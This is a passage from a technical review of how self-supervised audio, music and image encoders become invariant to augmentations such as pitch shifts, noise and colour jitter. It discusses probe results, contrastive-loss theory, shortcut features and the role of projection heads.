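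The base model that Plachouras and colleagues tested has a similar problem. *InsideSSL* (Sadok and Alameda-Pineda, 2026) measured how widely the vectors for a recording's slices spread across dimensions at each layer. The spread stayed high in HuBERT and most other encoders, but in wav2vec 2.0 it collapsed near the last layer, almost to the level of a plain spectrogram.

They also measured invariance with a contrastive loss, which has a built-in baseline because it compares two altered copies of a slice with each other and with other slices. By this measure, HuBERT stayed robust through its last layer, while wav2vec 2.0 became much less robust about 90% of the way through its layers. The alterations were noise, pitch shifts, volume changes and masking, but not reverberation. Even so, if the reverberation test used the last layer, subtracting a random-pair baseline could easily reverse its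 ranking of these two encoders.

### Speed, pitch and noise

Among the eight models, probes estimated the size of a pitch shift, a time stretch or added noise most accurately from Whisper's embeddings. Whisper's embeddings also gave the most accurate estimates of speech rate, in words per second, followed by HuBERT's and UniSpeech's. wav2vec 2.0 did well on time stretching and noise but failed on pitch. XVector did badly on pitch and noise with a one-layer probe but well with a larger one, so its embeddings encode this information nonlinearly.

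Whisper's lead on time stretching may come from padding. Its encoder works on 30-second windows and pads shorter recordings with silence. Slowing a recording down leaves less silence in the window, so unless the test removes the padding before averaging over time, a probe could recover the amount of stretch from the proportion of silence alone.

Whisper's lead on pitch is more surprising, because transcription requires little information about pitch. *An Empirical Analysis of Task-Induced Encoder Bias in Fréchet Audio Distance* (2026) found that, of the encoders it compared, Whisper responded least to shifts of one or two semitones. But that experiment measured the distance between whole sets of embeddings, and a probe can detect a change that barely moves those sets. Plachouras and colleagues also used shifts of up to an octave, which alter a voice far more.

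The ranking roughly reversed in the embedding-prediction test. Encoders whose embeddings predicted speech rate well tended to do worse, especially under time stretching, and smaller models did better. Plachouras and colleagues hypothesize that grouping embeddings into tight clusters makes speech rate easy to predict but leaves the embedding space less smooth. Copying could also explain the result, as it could for the image encoders. A high copy baseline for the best-scoring encoders would support that explanation.

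### Training with other voices and altered voices

Two modified versions of HuBERT give better evidence about cause, because their designers trained matched models without the modification.

*WavLM* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2021) overlaid a second recording on one in five training recordings, for up to half its length. The network still had to predict the labels of the original recording's hidden slices, which encourages it to ignore the added voice. Removing this step from the base model raised the error rate for detecting who spoke when from 4.55% to 6.03%. Speaker identification accuracy barely changed, from 84.5% to 84.4%, and the word error rate in ordinary speech recognition fell slightly, from 6.21% to 6.08%.

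Training a network to ignore a second voice therefore made the voices easier to tell apart, probably because the network has to work out which voice to follow. The benchmark also lets each task draw on every layer, so information that the last layer has dropped can still help. The experiment doesn't test the effect of adding background noise, because the base model's training mixed in only voices. The larger WavLM models were trained with noise, but the published procedure adds it to only about 2% of recordings, and their training data also differed.

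Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *ContentVec*, set out to remove the speaker's identity and keep the words. They changed HuBERT's training in three places:

- A voice converter turned every recording into the same voice before HuBERT produced the labels to predict, so the labels contained little about the speaker.
- A contrastive loss matched two copies of each recording with randomly scaled pitch and formants. The factors went up to 1.4, or nearly six semitones, in either direction.
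- The part of the network that makes the predictions received a description of the speaker directly, so the encoder did not need to supply one.

The negatives in the contrastive loss came from other moments in the same recording. They all have the same speaker as the match, so the speaker's identity cannot help the network pick it out.

Speaker identification fell by as much as 36% compared with a HuBERT given the same extra round of training. In a test of whether a speech sound lies closer to another example of itself than to a similar sound, errors fell from 7.20% to 6.32% across speakers and from 6.01% to 5.13% within a single speaker. Removing any one of the three changes made both scores worse.

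The full recipe also made accents harder for a probe to identify, and the score for finding a spoken query in a collection of recordings dropped from 0.089 to 0.059. Scaling pitch and formants was meant to alter only the speaker, but the recipe weakened other properties of the voice too. Speaker information dropped most sharply around the layers where Qian and colleagues applied the contrastive loss, so a test on an earlier layer would find much less invariance.

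### Noise in speech and noise in pauses

Kovalev and Manocha also looked at whether larger movements of the embedding mean worse performance. They used recordings of actors repeating a sentence, and measured movement relative to the distance between the embeddings of two takes by the same actor. This is a useful alternative to the random-pair baseline because it compares noise with a change that people regard as trivial. The self-supervised encoders were very sensitive by this measure. White noise in the pauses moved their embeddings as far as a second take did, even when the noise was at least 24 dB quieter than the recording's own background. Whisper was less sensitive, and its embeddings moved that far when the noise was 4 to 18 dB below the background.

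When a sound ran through the whole recording, the distance the embedding moved was a good predictor of how much task performance fell. Across seven sounds and four tasks, the rank correlation between the two averaged 0.81 to 0.88. This relation did not hold when comparing the same sound placed during speech and in pauses. At a signal-to-noise ratio of 30 dB, sounds in pauses nearly always moved the embedding further, but sounds during speech usually reduced performance more. At 20 dB, continuous sounds added 5.6 percentage points to the word error rate during speech, compared with 0.5 in pauses. Emotion recognition was an exception, with little difference in performance between the two placements.

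Much of this comes from averaging over time. Pauses made up 53% of the actors' recordings, so they count for more than half of the average embedding although they contain no words. Leaving out the pauses removes most of the effect. When Kovalev and Manocha averaged only over speech slices that contained none of the added sound, the embedding still moved 28% as far, because these networks pass information between neighbouring moments. For a transcription system, it is better to test invariance on the speech slices and to report the share of silence in any test that uses whole recordings.

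### Separate embeddings for structure and timbre

A melody stays recognisable when transposed, but Guo and Dixon (2026), in *Equivariant Music Transformer*, found that standard music transformers give transposed or delayed copies of a passage uncorrelated representations. The mismatch grew with model size and longer training.

Some music generators are designed to encode structure (notes and rhythm) and timbre (the quality that distinguishes a flute from a violin) in separate embeddings, so that a user can keep the notes and change the instrument. In *Evaluating Disentangled Representations for Controllable Music Generation*, Ibáñez-Martínez, Nkama and colleagues (2026) retrained three such models (SS-VQ-VAE, TS-DSAE and AFTER) on the same 145-hour collection of synthetic music and ran Plachouras and colleagues' tests on them.

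The timbre embeddings should be invariant to pitch and tempo. Their cosine similarities were only 0.49 to 0.67 under pitch shifts, but 0.96 or higher under time stretching. Despite this apparent invariance to tempo, the embeddings still contained tempo information. When a probe that predicted tempo from the structure embedding was also given the timbre embedding, its error fell sharply in every model. For AFTER, whose timbre embedding had a similarity of 0.996 under time stretching, the squared error roughly halved, from 0.745 to 0.363. For SS-VQ-VAE, it fell from 0.496 to about 0.02.

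The structure embeddings did well on embedding prediction, and TS-DSAE did best, with cosine similarities of 0.965 for pitch shifts and 0.974 for time stretches. The predictor probably got these scores by copying its input. The errors in the parameter-prediction test suggest that the parameters were scaled to a range of width 1, which would put chance level at a squared error of 0.083. TS-DSAE scored 0.090 on pitch shifts and 0.079 on time stretches, so the probe recovered almost no information about the parameters. Of the three models, only SS-VQ-VAE clearly beat chance, with an error of 0.032 on time stretches. The probes were linear, and a larger one might do better.

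Ibáñez-Martínez and colleagues also trained AFTER with parts of its training method removed. Without the pitch and tempo augmentations, the timbre embedding's similarity under pitch shifts rose slightly, from 0.546 to 0.576, although removing them should have made the embedding less invariant. Without the adversarial loss, which penalises the model when one embedding contains information that belongs in the other, the similarity fell to 0.366. The rise is small enough to be chance, since a second training run might differ by as much, but it suggests that the augmentations had little effect on this invariance.

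### Representing the effect instead of the sound

To copy the distortion on a guitar track, sound engineers need an embedding that captures the distortion and ignores the guitar, which is the reverse of the usual invariance. Lee, Martínez-Ramírez and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring the Design Space of Representation Learning for Audio Transformations*, compared every combination of three objectives for learning such embeddings, holding the network, data and training time fixed.

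The consistency objective pulls together the embeddings of different recordings that have had the same effects applied. The description objective matches each recording to a list of its effects and their settings. The equivariance objective trains the model to predict the embedding of the processed recording from that of the unprocessed one plus a representation of the effects. Each model produces an embedding of the processed audio and computes from it a second embedding that represents only the effects.

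In the main test, the model had to find the recording with the same effect as a query recording among 20 candidates, so chance was 5%. In the hardest version, the right answer used a different instrument from the query, while all the wrong answers used the same source recording as the query. This resembles the neg-same test for JPEG settings, with the roles of content and processing swapped. A version of CLAP scored 69% when all the candidates came from the same source and 1% in the hardest version, because it matched recordings by content.

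| Objectives | Same source | Different instrument | Source type read from effects embedding | Identifying the effects (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | 83.8% | 48.8% | 67.2% | 58.3 |
| Description | 87.7% | 46.6% | 83.1% | 59.6 |
| Equivariance | 81.8% | 24.4% | 93.5% | 57.6 |
| Consistency and description | 87.1% | 49.8% | 85.0% | 59.9 |
| Consistency and equivariance | 86.6% | 49.2% | 88.9% | 59.6 |
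| Description and equivariance | 89.2% | 40.7% | 90.6% | 59.3 |
| All three | 87.3% | 48.7% | 89.4% | 60.9 |

The fourth column gives a probe's accuracy at telling drums, bass, vocals and other sources apart, and lower is better. F1, in the last column, combines the share of applied effects that a probe finds with the share of its guesses that are right.

Equivariance was the weakest objective on its own. Adding it to the other two slightly improved the probe's identification of effects and slightly lowered retrieval. Lee and colleagues point out that it leaks more of the source into the effects embedding, since predicting the processed recording requires information about its content. But adding the description objective to consistency raised the leak almost as much, from 67% to 85%, while retrieval across instruments improved by one point. How well a probe identifies the source is therefore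 a poor guide to whether the source will interfere with retrieval.

In the model with all three objectives, the effects embedding was better for search across instruments (48.7% against 40.4%), and the processed-audio embedding was better for probes (an F1 of 60.9 against 57.1). The effects embedding is a function of the processed-audio embedding, so it cannot contain more information, but it is better for search because the effects account for more of the distance between its points.

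### PESTO, a pitch estimator built on equivariance

PESTO estimates the pitch of a single voice or instrument and needs no pitch labels for training. Riou, Lattner and colleagues (2023) introduced it, and Riou, Torres and colleagues (2025) published the improved version described here.

The method starts from a spectrum with three frequency bins per semitone. On this scale, transposing a sound slides its whole pattern along by a fixed number of bins, so cutting two equal windows from one spectrum, k bins apart, gives two views with a known pitch difference. The network outputs a probability for each of 384 pitch bins. Call these y for the first view and y⁽ᵏ⁾ for the second. If the network is equivariant, the second set is the first moved along by k places:

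y⁽ᵏ⁾ᵢ₊ₖ = yᵢ.

Three losses encourage this. One compares the outputs for a clean view and for a copy with added noise or altered volume, which should be the same. Another compares y and y⁽ᵏ⁾ bin by bin after undoing the shift. The third first reduces each output to a single number,

s(y) = αy₁ + α²y₂ + … + α³⁸⁴y₃₈₄, with α = 2^(1/36),

and penalises any difference between s(y⁽ᵏ⁾)/s(y) and αᵏ. Since 36 bins make an octave, s(y) behaves like a frequency. If all the probability moves from bin 100 to bin 112, a rise of four semitones, the ratio is α¹², or 1.26, which is also the ratio of the two frequencies. Unlike the bin-by-bin comparison, this loss grows with the size of the pitch error.

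These losses determine only relative pitch, because adding a constant to every pitch estimate would leave them unchanged. Riou and colleagues find the constant by running the trained network on synthetic tones of known pitch.

PESTO's estimate was within half a semitone for 97.7% of the pitched moments in MIR-1K, a collection of amateur singing, and for 97.0% in MDB-stem-synth, a collection of resynthesised instruments. The 2023 version of PESTO scored 96.1% and 95.5%. CREPE, a supervised estimator with 170 times as many parameters, scored 97.5% and 97.3%. PENN, also supervised, reached 99.6% on the instruments after training on similar data, but its accuracy fell sharply on unfamiliar sounds. When trained only on speech, PENN scored 51.6% on the instruments and PESTO scored 96.3%.

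Much of this result comes from the architecture. Every layer preserves shifts along the frequency axis, including the last, a Toeplitz layer, whose weights depend only on the distance between an input bin and an output bin. Replacing it with an ordinary layer reduced accuracy on the singing to 1.3%. Accuracy was still 88.2% when the network kept the Toeplitz layer and trained with only the noise-and-volume loss, which involves no transposition. Dropping just the ratio loss lowered accuracy on the singing by half a percentage point and slightly raised it on the two collections the network had not trained on.

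Equivariance to pitch did not make the model robust to accompaniment. When the backing music was as loud as the singer, the score of a version trained on clean vocals fell from 97.2% to 46.8%. Mixing backing music into the training views raised the score to as much as 82.5%.

Training for equivariance also does not guarantee that an encoder represents harmony in a usable form. Hawley (2026), in *Helping Music Co-Creation Agents 'Listen' Well*, trained an encoder of written notes so that distances between embeddings reflected shifts in pitch and time. Linear probes on this encoder scored only 0.18 for chords and 0.16 for keys, where chance is 0.05. Adding a small loss based on chord labels raised these scores to 0.54 and 0.70, although the encoder's training used no key labels.

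## How a contrastive loss turns augmentations into invariance

Published encoders differ in so many ways that comparing them rarely reveals which part of the training made them invariant. The formula for the loss is a more direct way to find out, because we can use it to work out whether discarding a given piece of information would lower the loss, raise it, or leave it unchanged.

### The InfoNCE loss

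SimCLR, MoCo and many other contrastive methods use a loss called InfoNCE. Take one view of an input, and let z be the network's output for it, scaled to length 1. Let z⁺ be the output for the other view of the same input, and let z₁ to z_M be the outputs for views of M other inputs, called negatives. The loss for this view is

−ln [ e^(z·z⁺/τ) / (e^(z·z⁺/τ) + e^(z·z₁/τ) + … + e^(z·z_M/τ)) ].

Each product is a cosine similarity because all the vectors have length 1. The fraction is the probability of picking z⁺ from M + 1 candidates when more similar candidates are more likely to be picked. With 255 negatives, a network that gives every input the same output assigns each candidate a probability of 1/256, so its loss is ln 256, or about 5.55.

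The temperature τ is a constant that the designer chooses. At a low temperature, the negatives most similar to z account for nearly all of the sum, so training concentrates on inputs the network almost confuses. At a high temperature, all the negatives count about equally. Chen and colleagues, who introduced SimCLR, tried four temperatures. A linear probe on ImageNet scored 64.4% at 0.1, compared with 59.7% at 0.05 and 60.7% at 0.5.

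Wang and Isola (2020), in *Understanding Contrastive Representation Learning through Alignment and Uniformity on the Hypersphere*, showed that the loss combines two pressures. As the number of negatives grows, the loss minus ln M approaches

−(1/τ) · (average of z·z⁺) + average over z of ln(average over z⁻ of e^(z·z⁻/τ)),

where z⁻ is the output for a random input. The first term is lowest when the two views of every input have exactly the same output, which Wang and Isola call alignment. The second is lowest when the outputs for different inputs spread evenly over the sphere of unit vectors, which they call uniformity.

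Alignment is invariance to the training augmentations. It compares two altered copies of an input, not an altered copy and the original, so it matches the second of Devillers and Lefort's two definitions. Without uniformity, the network could achieve alignment by giving every input the same output. Uniformity also makes the network keep information about the input, since outputs can only be spread apart if they differ between inputs.

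Wang and Isola measured uniformity by taking the logarithm of the average of e^(−t‖z − z′‖²) over random pairs, often with t = 2. An average cosine would not work, because it is lowest whenever the outputs sum to zero. If half of all photographs share one output and the other half share the opposite one, the average cosine is 0, although the outputs distinguish only two kinds of photograph. The random-pair baseline has the same weakness, so a baseline of 0 doesn't prove that an encoder's embeddings are well spread.

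Wang and Isola trained 306 encoders on STL-10 and found that those with both good alignment and good uniformity classified images best. Fine-tuning a mediocre encoder for only one of the two properties lowered its accuracy, while fine-tuning for both raised it. Training only on measures of these properties gave 81.2% accuracy on STL-10, compared with 80.5% for the best encoder trained only with InfoNCE. For sentence encoders, training on the two measures did worse, at 73.8% against 77.5% on film reviews. The two properties therefore seem to explain most of what InfoNCE does for images, but the evidence is weaker for text.

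No network can achieve both perfect alignment and perfect uniformity on a finite training set. Perfect alignment maps all views of a photograph to one point, and a finite number of points cannot fill a sphere, so training results in a compromise between the two.

### The loss for coloured shapes

Suppose a network represents the earlier circles and squares in twelve hues, using one part of its output for shape and another for hue. The hues are evenly spaced around a circle, and each part accounts for half of the output's squared length. If training shifts the hue of each view by a random number of steps around the circle, the two views have the same shape but unrelated hues. The shape part contributes 0.5 to their similarity and the hue part contributes 0 on average, so the average similarity drops from 1 to 0.5.

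With a temperature of 0.5 and 255 negatives at a similarity of 0, the loss rises from

−ln[e² / (e² + 255)] = 3.57

to

−ln[e¹ / (e¹ + 255)] = 4.55.

The network can avoid this increase by using its whole output to encode shape. If the augmentations do not change hue, both views have the same hue and their similarity stays at 1. Recording hue then does not raise the loss, and it helps the network tell a red circle from a green one.

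This calculation uses only average similarities, which hardly matters for the positive pair but does matter for the negatives, because the exponential gives extra weight to the most similar ones. A fuller calculation draws the negatives at random from the 24 inputs and averages their exponentials. The table compares the network above with one that outputs 1 for a circle and −1 for a square.

| What the output records | Hue unchanged | Each view shifted by −1, 0 or +1 hour | Each view shifted by any number of hours |
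|---|---|---|---|
| Shape only | 4.87 | 4.87 | 4.87 |
| Shape and hue equally | 4.23 | 4.39 | 5.22 |

When augmentation leaves hue unchanged, a network that records hue has a lower loss than one that records only shape, because the shape-only network can't distinguish a red circle from any of the other circles. When augmentation can shift hue to any value, the shape-only network has the lower loss. With small shifts, recording hue is still better, since the two views remain closer in hue to each other than to most other inputs. Mild colour jitter therefore encourages a network to keep hue but represent it less precisely. This may partly explain why DINOv2, which trains with colour jitter, still represents colour well.

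### What theory can guarantee

von Kügelgen, Sharma and colleagues (2021), in *Self-Supervised Learning with Data Augmentations Provably Isolates Content from Style*, proved a general version of this result. In their model, a fixed process produces each image from a set of hidden factors. Augmentation can change some factors, called style, and always preserves the others, called content. They considered a network that minimises the squared distance between the outputs for two views, minus the entropy of its outputs, which measures how widely they spread. InfoNCE approaches an objective of this kind as the number of negatives grows. The theorem states that such a network's output contains all the information about content and none about style.

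The proof needs several assumptions:

- The process that produces images is smooth and invertible, so different factors always give different images.
- The factors are continuous, and practically every combination of them can occur.
- Every style factor has some chance of changing, and can move to any nearby value.
- The output has exactly as many numbers as there are content factors.
- Training reaches the best possible solution, with unlimited data.

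The fourth assumption is the hardest to meet, because nobody knows how many content factors a photograph has. In simulations, a network with too few outputs learned a mixture of some of the content, while one with too many used the extra outputs to encode style, because this increased the entropy. Real encoders have hundreds or thousands of outputs, so they may keep some information about the augmented properties for this reason alone.

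The theorem also allows the output to be any invertible function of the content factors, so a linear probe may be unable to read them. Nor does it prevent a probe from predicting style. In one simulation where style depended on content, a probe predicted content with an R² of 0.99 and style with an R² of 0.80, because it could infer much of the style from the content.

The loss treats every image as different from every other, so it does not by itself explain why images of the same class end up close together. *An Augmentation Overlap Theory of Contrastive Learning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, 2025) proves that a network can achieve perfect alignment and uniformity and still classify no better than chance. Something similar can happen with the coloured shapes. If training does not vary hue, shuffling the 24 outputs among the 24 inputs leaves the loss at 4.23, because each similarity occurs as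 often as before. After such a shuffle, a linear probe for shape may fail.

Their explanation is that augmented views of different images overlap. If training shifts hue freely, a red circle and a green circle can both produce a blue circle. Alignment pulls both originals towards that shared view, and so towards each other. Similarly, crops from photographs of two different cars may both show little more than a tyre. Augmentation has to be strong enough to link images of the same class, but not so strong that it links different classes.

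Cui, Wen and Wang (2025), in *An Augmentation-Aware Theory for Self-Supervised Contrastive Learning*, express this trade-off as an upper bound on classification loss. Besides the contrastive loss, the bound includes two distances between embeddings. The first is the distance from an augmented image to the nearest augmented copy of another image in its class, which generally shrinks as augmentation gets stronger. The second is the greatest distance between two augmented copies of the same image, which generally grows. An intermediate augmentation strength is therefore best.

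The bound is too loose to predict accuracy because it is divided by the probability that no negative belongs to the same class as the input. With 1,000 equally common classes and the 8,190 negatives in SimCLR's default setting, this makes the bound about 3,600 times larger. Cui and colleagues note that terms from other analyses could replace this probability. The bound is more useful for identifying which distances matter. But both the bound and the overlap theory concern classification, and pulling red and green circles together is harmful if the task is to recognise colour.

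### Features that no augmentation alters can still disappear

Leaving a property unaugmented doesn't guarantee that the network will keep it. Robinson, Sun and colleagues (2021), in *Can contrastive learning avoid shortcut solutions?*, prove that for any feature of the input, one network with the lowest possible InfoNCE loss distinguishes the feature's values and another ignores them. They assume that the features are independent and that each one varies evenly over a sphere of the same dimension as the output. A single feature is then enough to spread the outputs evenly, so the network can minimize the loss without the others. This is compatible with von Kügelgen and colleagues' theorem, which applies when the output has enough dimensions for all the content and the network's outputs fill that space.

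In practice, the features that survive training tend to be the easiest to learn. Robinson and colleagues trained 33 encoders on images that varied in colour, shape and texture, with ten values of each. In encoders with a lower InfoNCE loss, colour was easier for a linear probe to read, but shape and texture were harder. Colour is an easy feature because a probe can already read it well from an untrained network. Lowering the temperature improved shape and texture at the expense of colour. This is probably because a lower temperature puts more weight on the most similar negatives, which have the same colour, so the network has to use other features to tell them apart.

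*Intriguing Properties of Contrastive Losses* (Chen, Luo and Li, 2020) found a similar effect with images containing two handwritten digits. When both digits were 20 pixels across, a probe on a SimCLR encoder recognised them with 98.7% accuracy. When one digit was 80 pixels across, accuracy on the small one fell to 20.3%, close to the 16.5% of an untrained network. Lowering the temperature raised accuracy on the small digit only to 39.9%, while supervised training reached 99.0%. The augmentations were the same throughout, so the large digit must have made the small one unnecessary for the contrastive task.

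They also added channels to each image containing a random binary number, which augmentation never altered. A few bits were enough to stop the network from learning useful features from the image itself. Ten bits, for example, give 1,024 possible numbers. With 255 negatives, the chance that any of them shares the input's number is only 22%, so a network that uses only this number can nearly always find the match. Larger batches help very little, because each extra bit doubles the number of possible values.

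Colour is a natural shortcut of this kind, because two crops of the same photograph usually have similar colours. Chen and colleagues showed examples in which a histogram of pixel values was enough to tell photographs apart, and they conjectured that networks trained only with crops exploit this shortcut.

von Kügelgen and colleagues provide good evidence for the conjecture. They trained SimCLR-style encoders on computer-generated scenes, each containing one of seven objects under a spotlight, and then used probes to see what the outputs contained.

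| Property | Small crops only | Small crops and colour distortion |
|---|---|---|
| Object class (accuracy) | 14% | 100% |
| Background hue (R²) | 1.00 | 0.02 |
| Object position (R²) | 0.00 | 0.69 |
| Spotlight position (R²) | 0.00 | 0.93 |
| Object rotation (R²) | 0.00 | 0.56 |

With crops alone, the network learned the background hue perfectly and identified the object no better than chance. Adding colour distortion removed the information about hue and restored the rest. The researchers attribute the first network's loss of position to cropping, which makes position vary between views. In this experiment, the colour shortcut explains most of that loss better, because the network with colour distortion was trained on the same crops and kept a good deal of information about position.

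Colour jitter therefore makes the network less sensitive to colour and also stops it from using colour as a shortcut, so it has to learn other features. Blocking the shortcut explains why colour jitter is routine in training even though many tasks need colour. Shortcuts can also make an encoder insensitive to changes that its training never included, so an encoder needs to be tested even when its training augmentations are known.

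### What the projection head absorbs

The loss applies to the output of the projection head, not to the embedding that users keep. In the coloured-shapes example, the encoder could record both shape and hue, and the head could then drop hue. Under unrestricted hue shifts, the loss would be 4.87, the same as if the encoder had dropped hue. The embedding can therefore keep hue without raising the loss, but keeping it doesn't lower the loss either.

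Chen and colleagues tested whether real encoders keep such information. They added rotation, noise and Sobel filtering, which leaves mainly edges, to SimCLR's usual crops and colour changes. They then trained small nonlinear probes to identify which changes had been made to each image. The encoder and the head both output 2,048 numbers, so a smaller output could not explain any loss of information in the head.

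| What the probe had to identify | Chance | Before the head | After the head |
|---|---|---|---|
| Colour or greyscale | 80% | 99.3% | 97.4% |
| Which of four rotations | 25% | 67.6% | 25.6% |
| Original or with added noise | 50% | 99.5% | 59.6% |
| Original or Sobel-filtered | 50% | 96.6% | 56.3% |

The head removed nearly all the information about rotation and most of it about noise and filtering, while the embedding before it still contained plenty. Surprisingly, the head's output still revealed which images were grey, although training turned views grey at random. Alignment only has to bring the views of an image close together compared with other images, and a probe can detect the small differences that remain.

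The head also makes the embedding more useful for classification. In SimCLR, a linear probe on ImageNet scored more than ten percentage points higher on the head's input than on its output. Training without a head lowered accuracy by more than ten points.

Chaudhry (2026), in *The Geometry of Projection Heads*, measured distances instead of probe accuracy, using a small network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of tiny photographs. The head reduced the squared spread among rotated copies of an image about 22-fold, but much of this reduction was not specific to rotation, because the head shrank other distances too. The unsquared distance between rotated copies fell by a factor of 4.8, and the distance between classes fell by a factor of 3.9. Relative to the distance between classes, the rotated copies were only about 1.2 times closer together, with wide variation among the 15 images tested. Comparisons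 between layers therefore need a baseline, as comparisons between encoders do.

It is less clear why the encoder keeps information that the loss doesn't require. Chaudhry proves that an invariant head's output contains less information about the augmentations than the embedding it takes as input. But the theorem assumes that the embedding still changes with the augmentations, which is what needs explaining.

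Ouyang, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Projection Head is Secretly an Information Bottleneck*, offer a bound based on mutual information, written I(A; B), which measures how much knowing A reveals about B. If Z is the embedding, H the head's output, R the training target and Y the labels of a later task, then

I(Y; Z) ≥ I(Z; R) − I(Z; H) + I(R; Y).

They conclude that a good head should pass on what the training target requires and filter out the rest. When they compared heads on small image datasets, their estimates of the bound rose and fell with accuracy. But the proof uses the inequality I(Z; R) ≤ I(Z; H), so the first two terms of the bound sum to at most zero. The bound is therefore at most I(R; Y), the information that the training target shares with the labels. It can't explain why an embedding keeps colour or rotation when the target contains neither.

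Manna, Mandal and colleagues (2026), in *On the Role of the Projector in Contrastive Self-Supervised Learning*, suggest a more direct reason, which is that contrastive training reduces the number of directions in which outputs vary, mainly in the last layer before the loss. That layer is part of the head if there is one, and part of the encoder otherwise. Their mathematical analysis assumes linear layers, but they took their measurements on ordinary networks. When they trained a ResNet-50 without a head, the variation in its embeddings shrank sharply in many directions. Adding a head would protect the encoder because most of this reduction would happen in the head instead. This account explains why embeddings keep more information in general, but not why they keep hue or rotation in particular.

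### Training without negatives, and masked prediction

Several methods match augmented views without pushing different inputs apart, so they need another way to prevent collapse. BYOL trains a network to predict what a slowly updated copy of itself outputs for the other view. Barlow Twins computes the correlations, across a batch of images, between each entry of one view's output and each entry of the other's. It pushes the correlations between matching entries towards 1 and the rest towards 0. VICReg also penalises correlations between different entries.

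| Method | What training matches | What prevents collapse |
|---|---|---|
| SimCLR, MoCo | Two views | Negatives |
| BYOL | Two views | An extra prediction network and a slowly updated copy |
| Barlow Twins, VICReg | Two views | Penalties that keep the entries from repeating each other |
| DINO | Two views | A slowly updated teacher with normalised outputs |
| Masked autoencoder | Predicted and actual pixels | The pixels differ between images |

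All the methods that match two views push towards invariance in much the same way. In Barlow Twins, for example, an entry that records a fully randomised hue has a correlation of 0 between views instead of 1, which raises the loss. In von Kügelgen and colleagues' experiment on computer-generated scenes, Barlow Twins gave mostly the same results as SimCLR.

These methods may differ more in how strongly they encourage a network to keep everything else. InfoNCE encourages this by spreading out the network's outputs. It is an open question whether BYOL's design has an equivalent effect, so the theorem about content and style does not cover BYOL. Removing negatives doesn't seem to prevent shortcuts either. In preliminary tests by Chen, Luo and Li, BYOL also failed to learn useful features when the images came with random bits.

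Chaudhry examined publicly released models together with their projection heads and found that DINO's head compresses the embedding into fewer dimensions. VICReg's head expands it, because the penalty on correlations requires the output to use all its dimensions.

A masked autoencoder is trained to fill in hidden pixels, including their colours, rather than to match two views of an image. If the whole photograph were hue-shifted or blurred before training, the hidden pixels would change too, so the network would still need to represent the hue or blur to predict them. Masked reconstruction should therefore favour properties that neighbouring patches share, such as lighting, hue and the degree of compression. Noise that varies independently from pixel to pixel doesn't help to predict what is hidden, so the encoder can drop it. This fits the earlier results that masked encoders preserved colour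 structure well and were less invariant to JPEG compression than contrastive ones.

Some experimental evidence supports the idea that reconstruction resists shortcuts. Chen, Luo and Li found that random bits did much less harm to a variational autoencoder, a network that compresses images and then reconstructs them. It receives the whole image but must reproduce every pixel, so encoding the random bits is not enough. Adding reconstruction to contrastive training is a less certain remedy. *Learning the Unlearned* (2024) describes it as requiring too much computation at CLIP's scale, and Robinson and colleagues cite an attempt that protected some features but harmed others.

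Masked prediction can still produce invariance to information that its targets omit. HuBERT predicts cluster labels instead of sound, so encoding information that is missing from the labels does less to reduce its loss. ContentVec uses this by converting all the recordings to one voice before computing the labels. DINOv2 combines masked prediction with matched views, so the argument about colour jitter applies to it too.

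A contrastive loss doesn't require augmented views. wav2vec 2.0 uses one with masked segments of audio, and CLIP uses one to match images with captions. Neither objective directly trains a network to give two augmented copies of an input the same embedding.

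## What is gained and lost when the augmentations change

Ericsson and Gouk trained three encoders that differ only in their augmentations. Each is a ResNet-50 trained on ImageNet for 200 epochs with MoCo-v2. The Default model used the usual augmentations, which are random crops resized to a fixed size, horizontal flips, colour jitter, occasional greyscaling and blur. The Spatial model used only the crops and flips. The Appearance model used only the jitter, greyscaling and blur.

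They altered 1,000 photographs in 18 ways and measured how similar each encoder's embeddings were before and after each alteration. The scores below are cosine similarities after whitening, so unrelated photographs would average about 0.

| Alteration | Default | Spatial | Appearance | Untrained network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hue shift | 0.93 | 0.42 | 0.99 | 0.60 |
| Greyscaling | 0.96 | 0.65 | 1.00 | 0.81 |
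| Blur | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.73 | 0.48 |
| Rotation | 0.45 | 0.70 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Sideways or vertical shift | 0.92 | 0.95 | 0.71 | 0.40 |

The Spatial model was the most invariant to changes in position and the Appearance model to changes in colour, with the Default model in between. None of the three saw rotated images in training, so the Spatial model's score of 0.70 for rotation must come from crops and flips. Augmentations therefore also produce some invariance to related changes.

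The Spatial model was less invariant to hue than the untrained network, as one would expect if it learned to use colour to match two crops of the same photograph. The Default model was less invariant to blur than the untrained network, which is harder to explain because it trained with blur. The test used blur up to ten times as wide as in training, but that alone can't explain the result, because the Appearance model trained with the same blur and scored 0.73. Adding crops and flips must somehow have made the network depend more on fine detail.

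### Real changes and real tasks

These differences also appeared in real photographs. For objects seen from different viewpoints, the average similarity was 0.77 for Default, 0.88 for Spatial and 0.64 for Appearance. For photographs at different exposures, the order reversed, with 0.90 for Default, 0.69 for Spatial and 0.96 for Appearance. Lighting was an exception. The Spatial model was the most invariant when a spotlight moved around an object in a dark room, probably because the moving light reveals different parts of the object, much as a crop does.

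On computer-generated scenes, probes predicted the colour of a spotlight with an R² of 0.91 from the Spatial model and 0.22 from the Appearance model. For an object's rotation about three axes, R² was 0.62 to 0.67 with the Spatial model and 0.79 to 0.84 with the Appearance model, so even the Spatial model kept a good deal of information about rotation.

Ericsson and Gouk then trained linear probes for six tasks. They also concatenated the embeddings of all three models and, as a control, those of three separately trained Default models. The first three rows are accuracies and the rest are R².

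| Task | Default | Spatial | Appearance | All three joined | Three Defaults joined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Objects (CIFAR-10) | 0.96 | 0.92 | 0.84 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Objects (Caltech-101) | 0.87 | 0.65 | 0.57 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Flower species | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.20 | 0.81 | 0.83 |
| Facial landmarks (300W) | 0.47 | 0.17 | 0.68 | 0.65 | 0.52 |
| Facial landmarks (CelebA) | 0.60 | 0.49 | 0.62 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
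| Body pose | 0.29 | 0.24 | 0.25 | 0.33 | 0.31 |

Spatial did better than Appearance on recognition tasks, but Appearance did much better at finding the eyes, nose and mouth in a face. The two performed almost equally on body pose, so the evidence that the better choice depends on the task comes mainly from faces.

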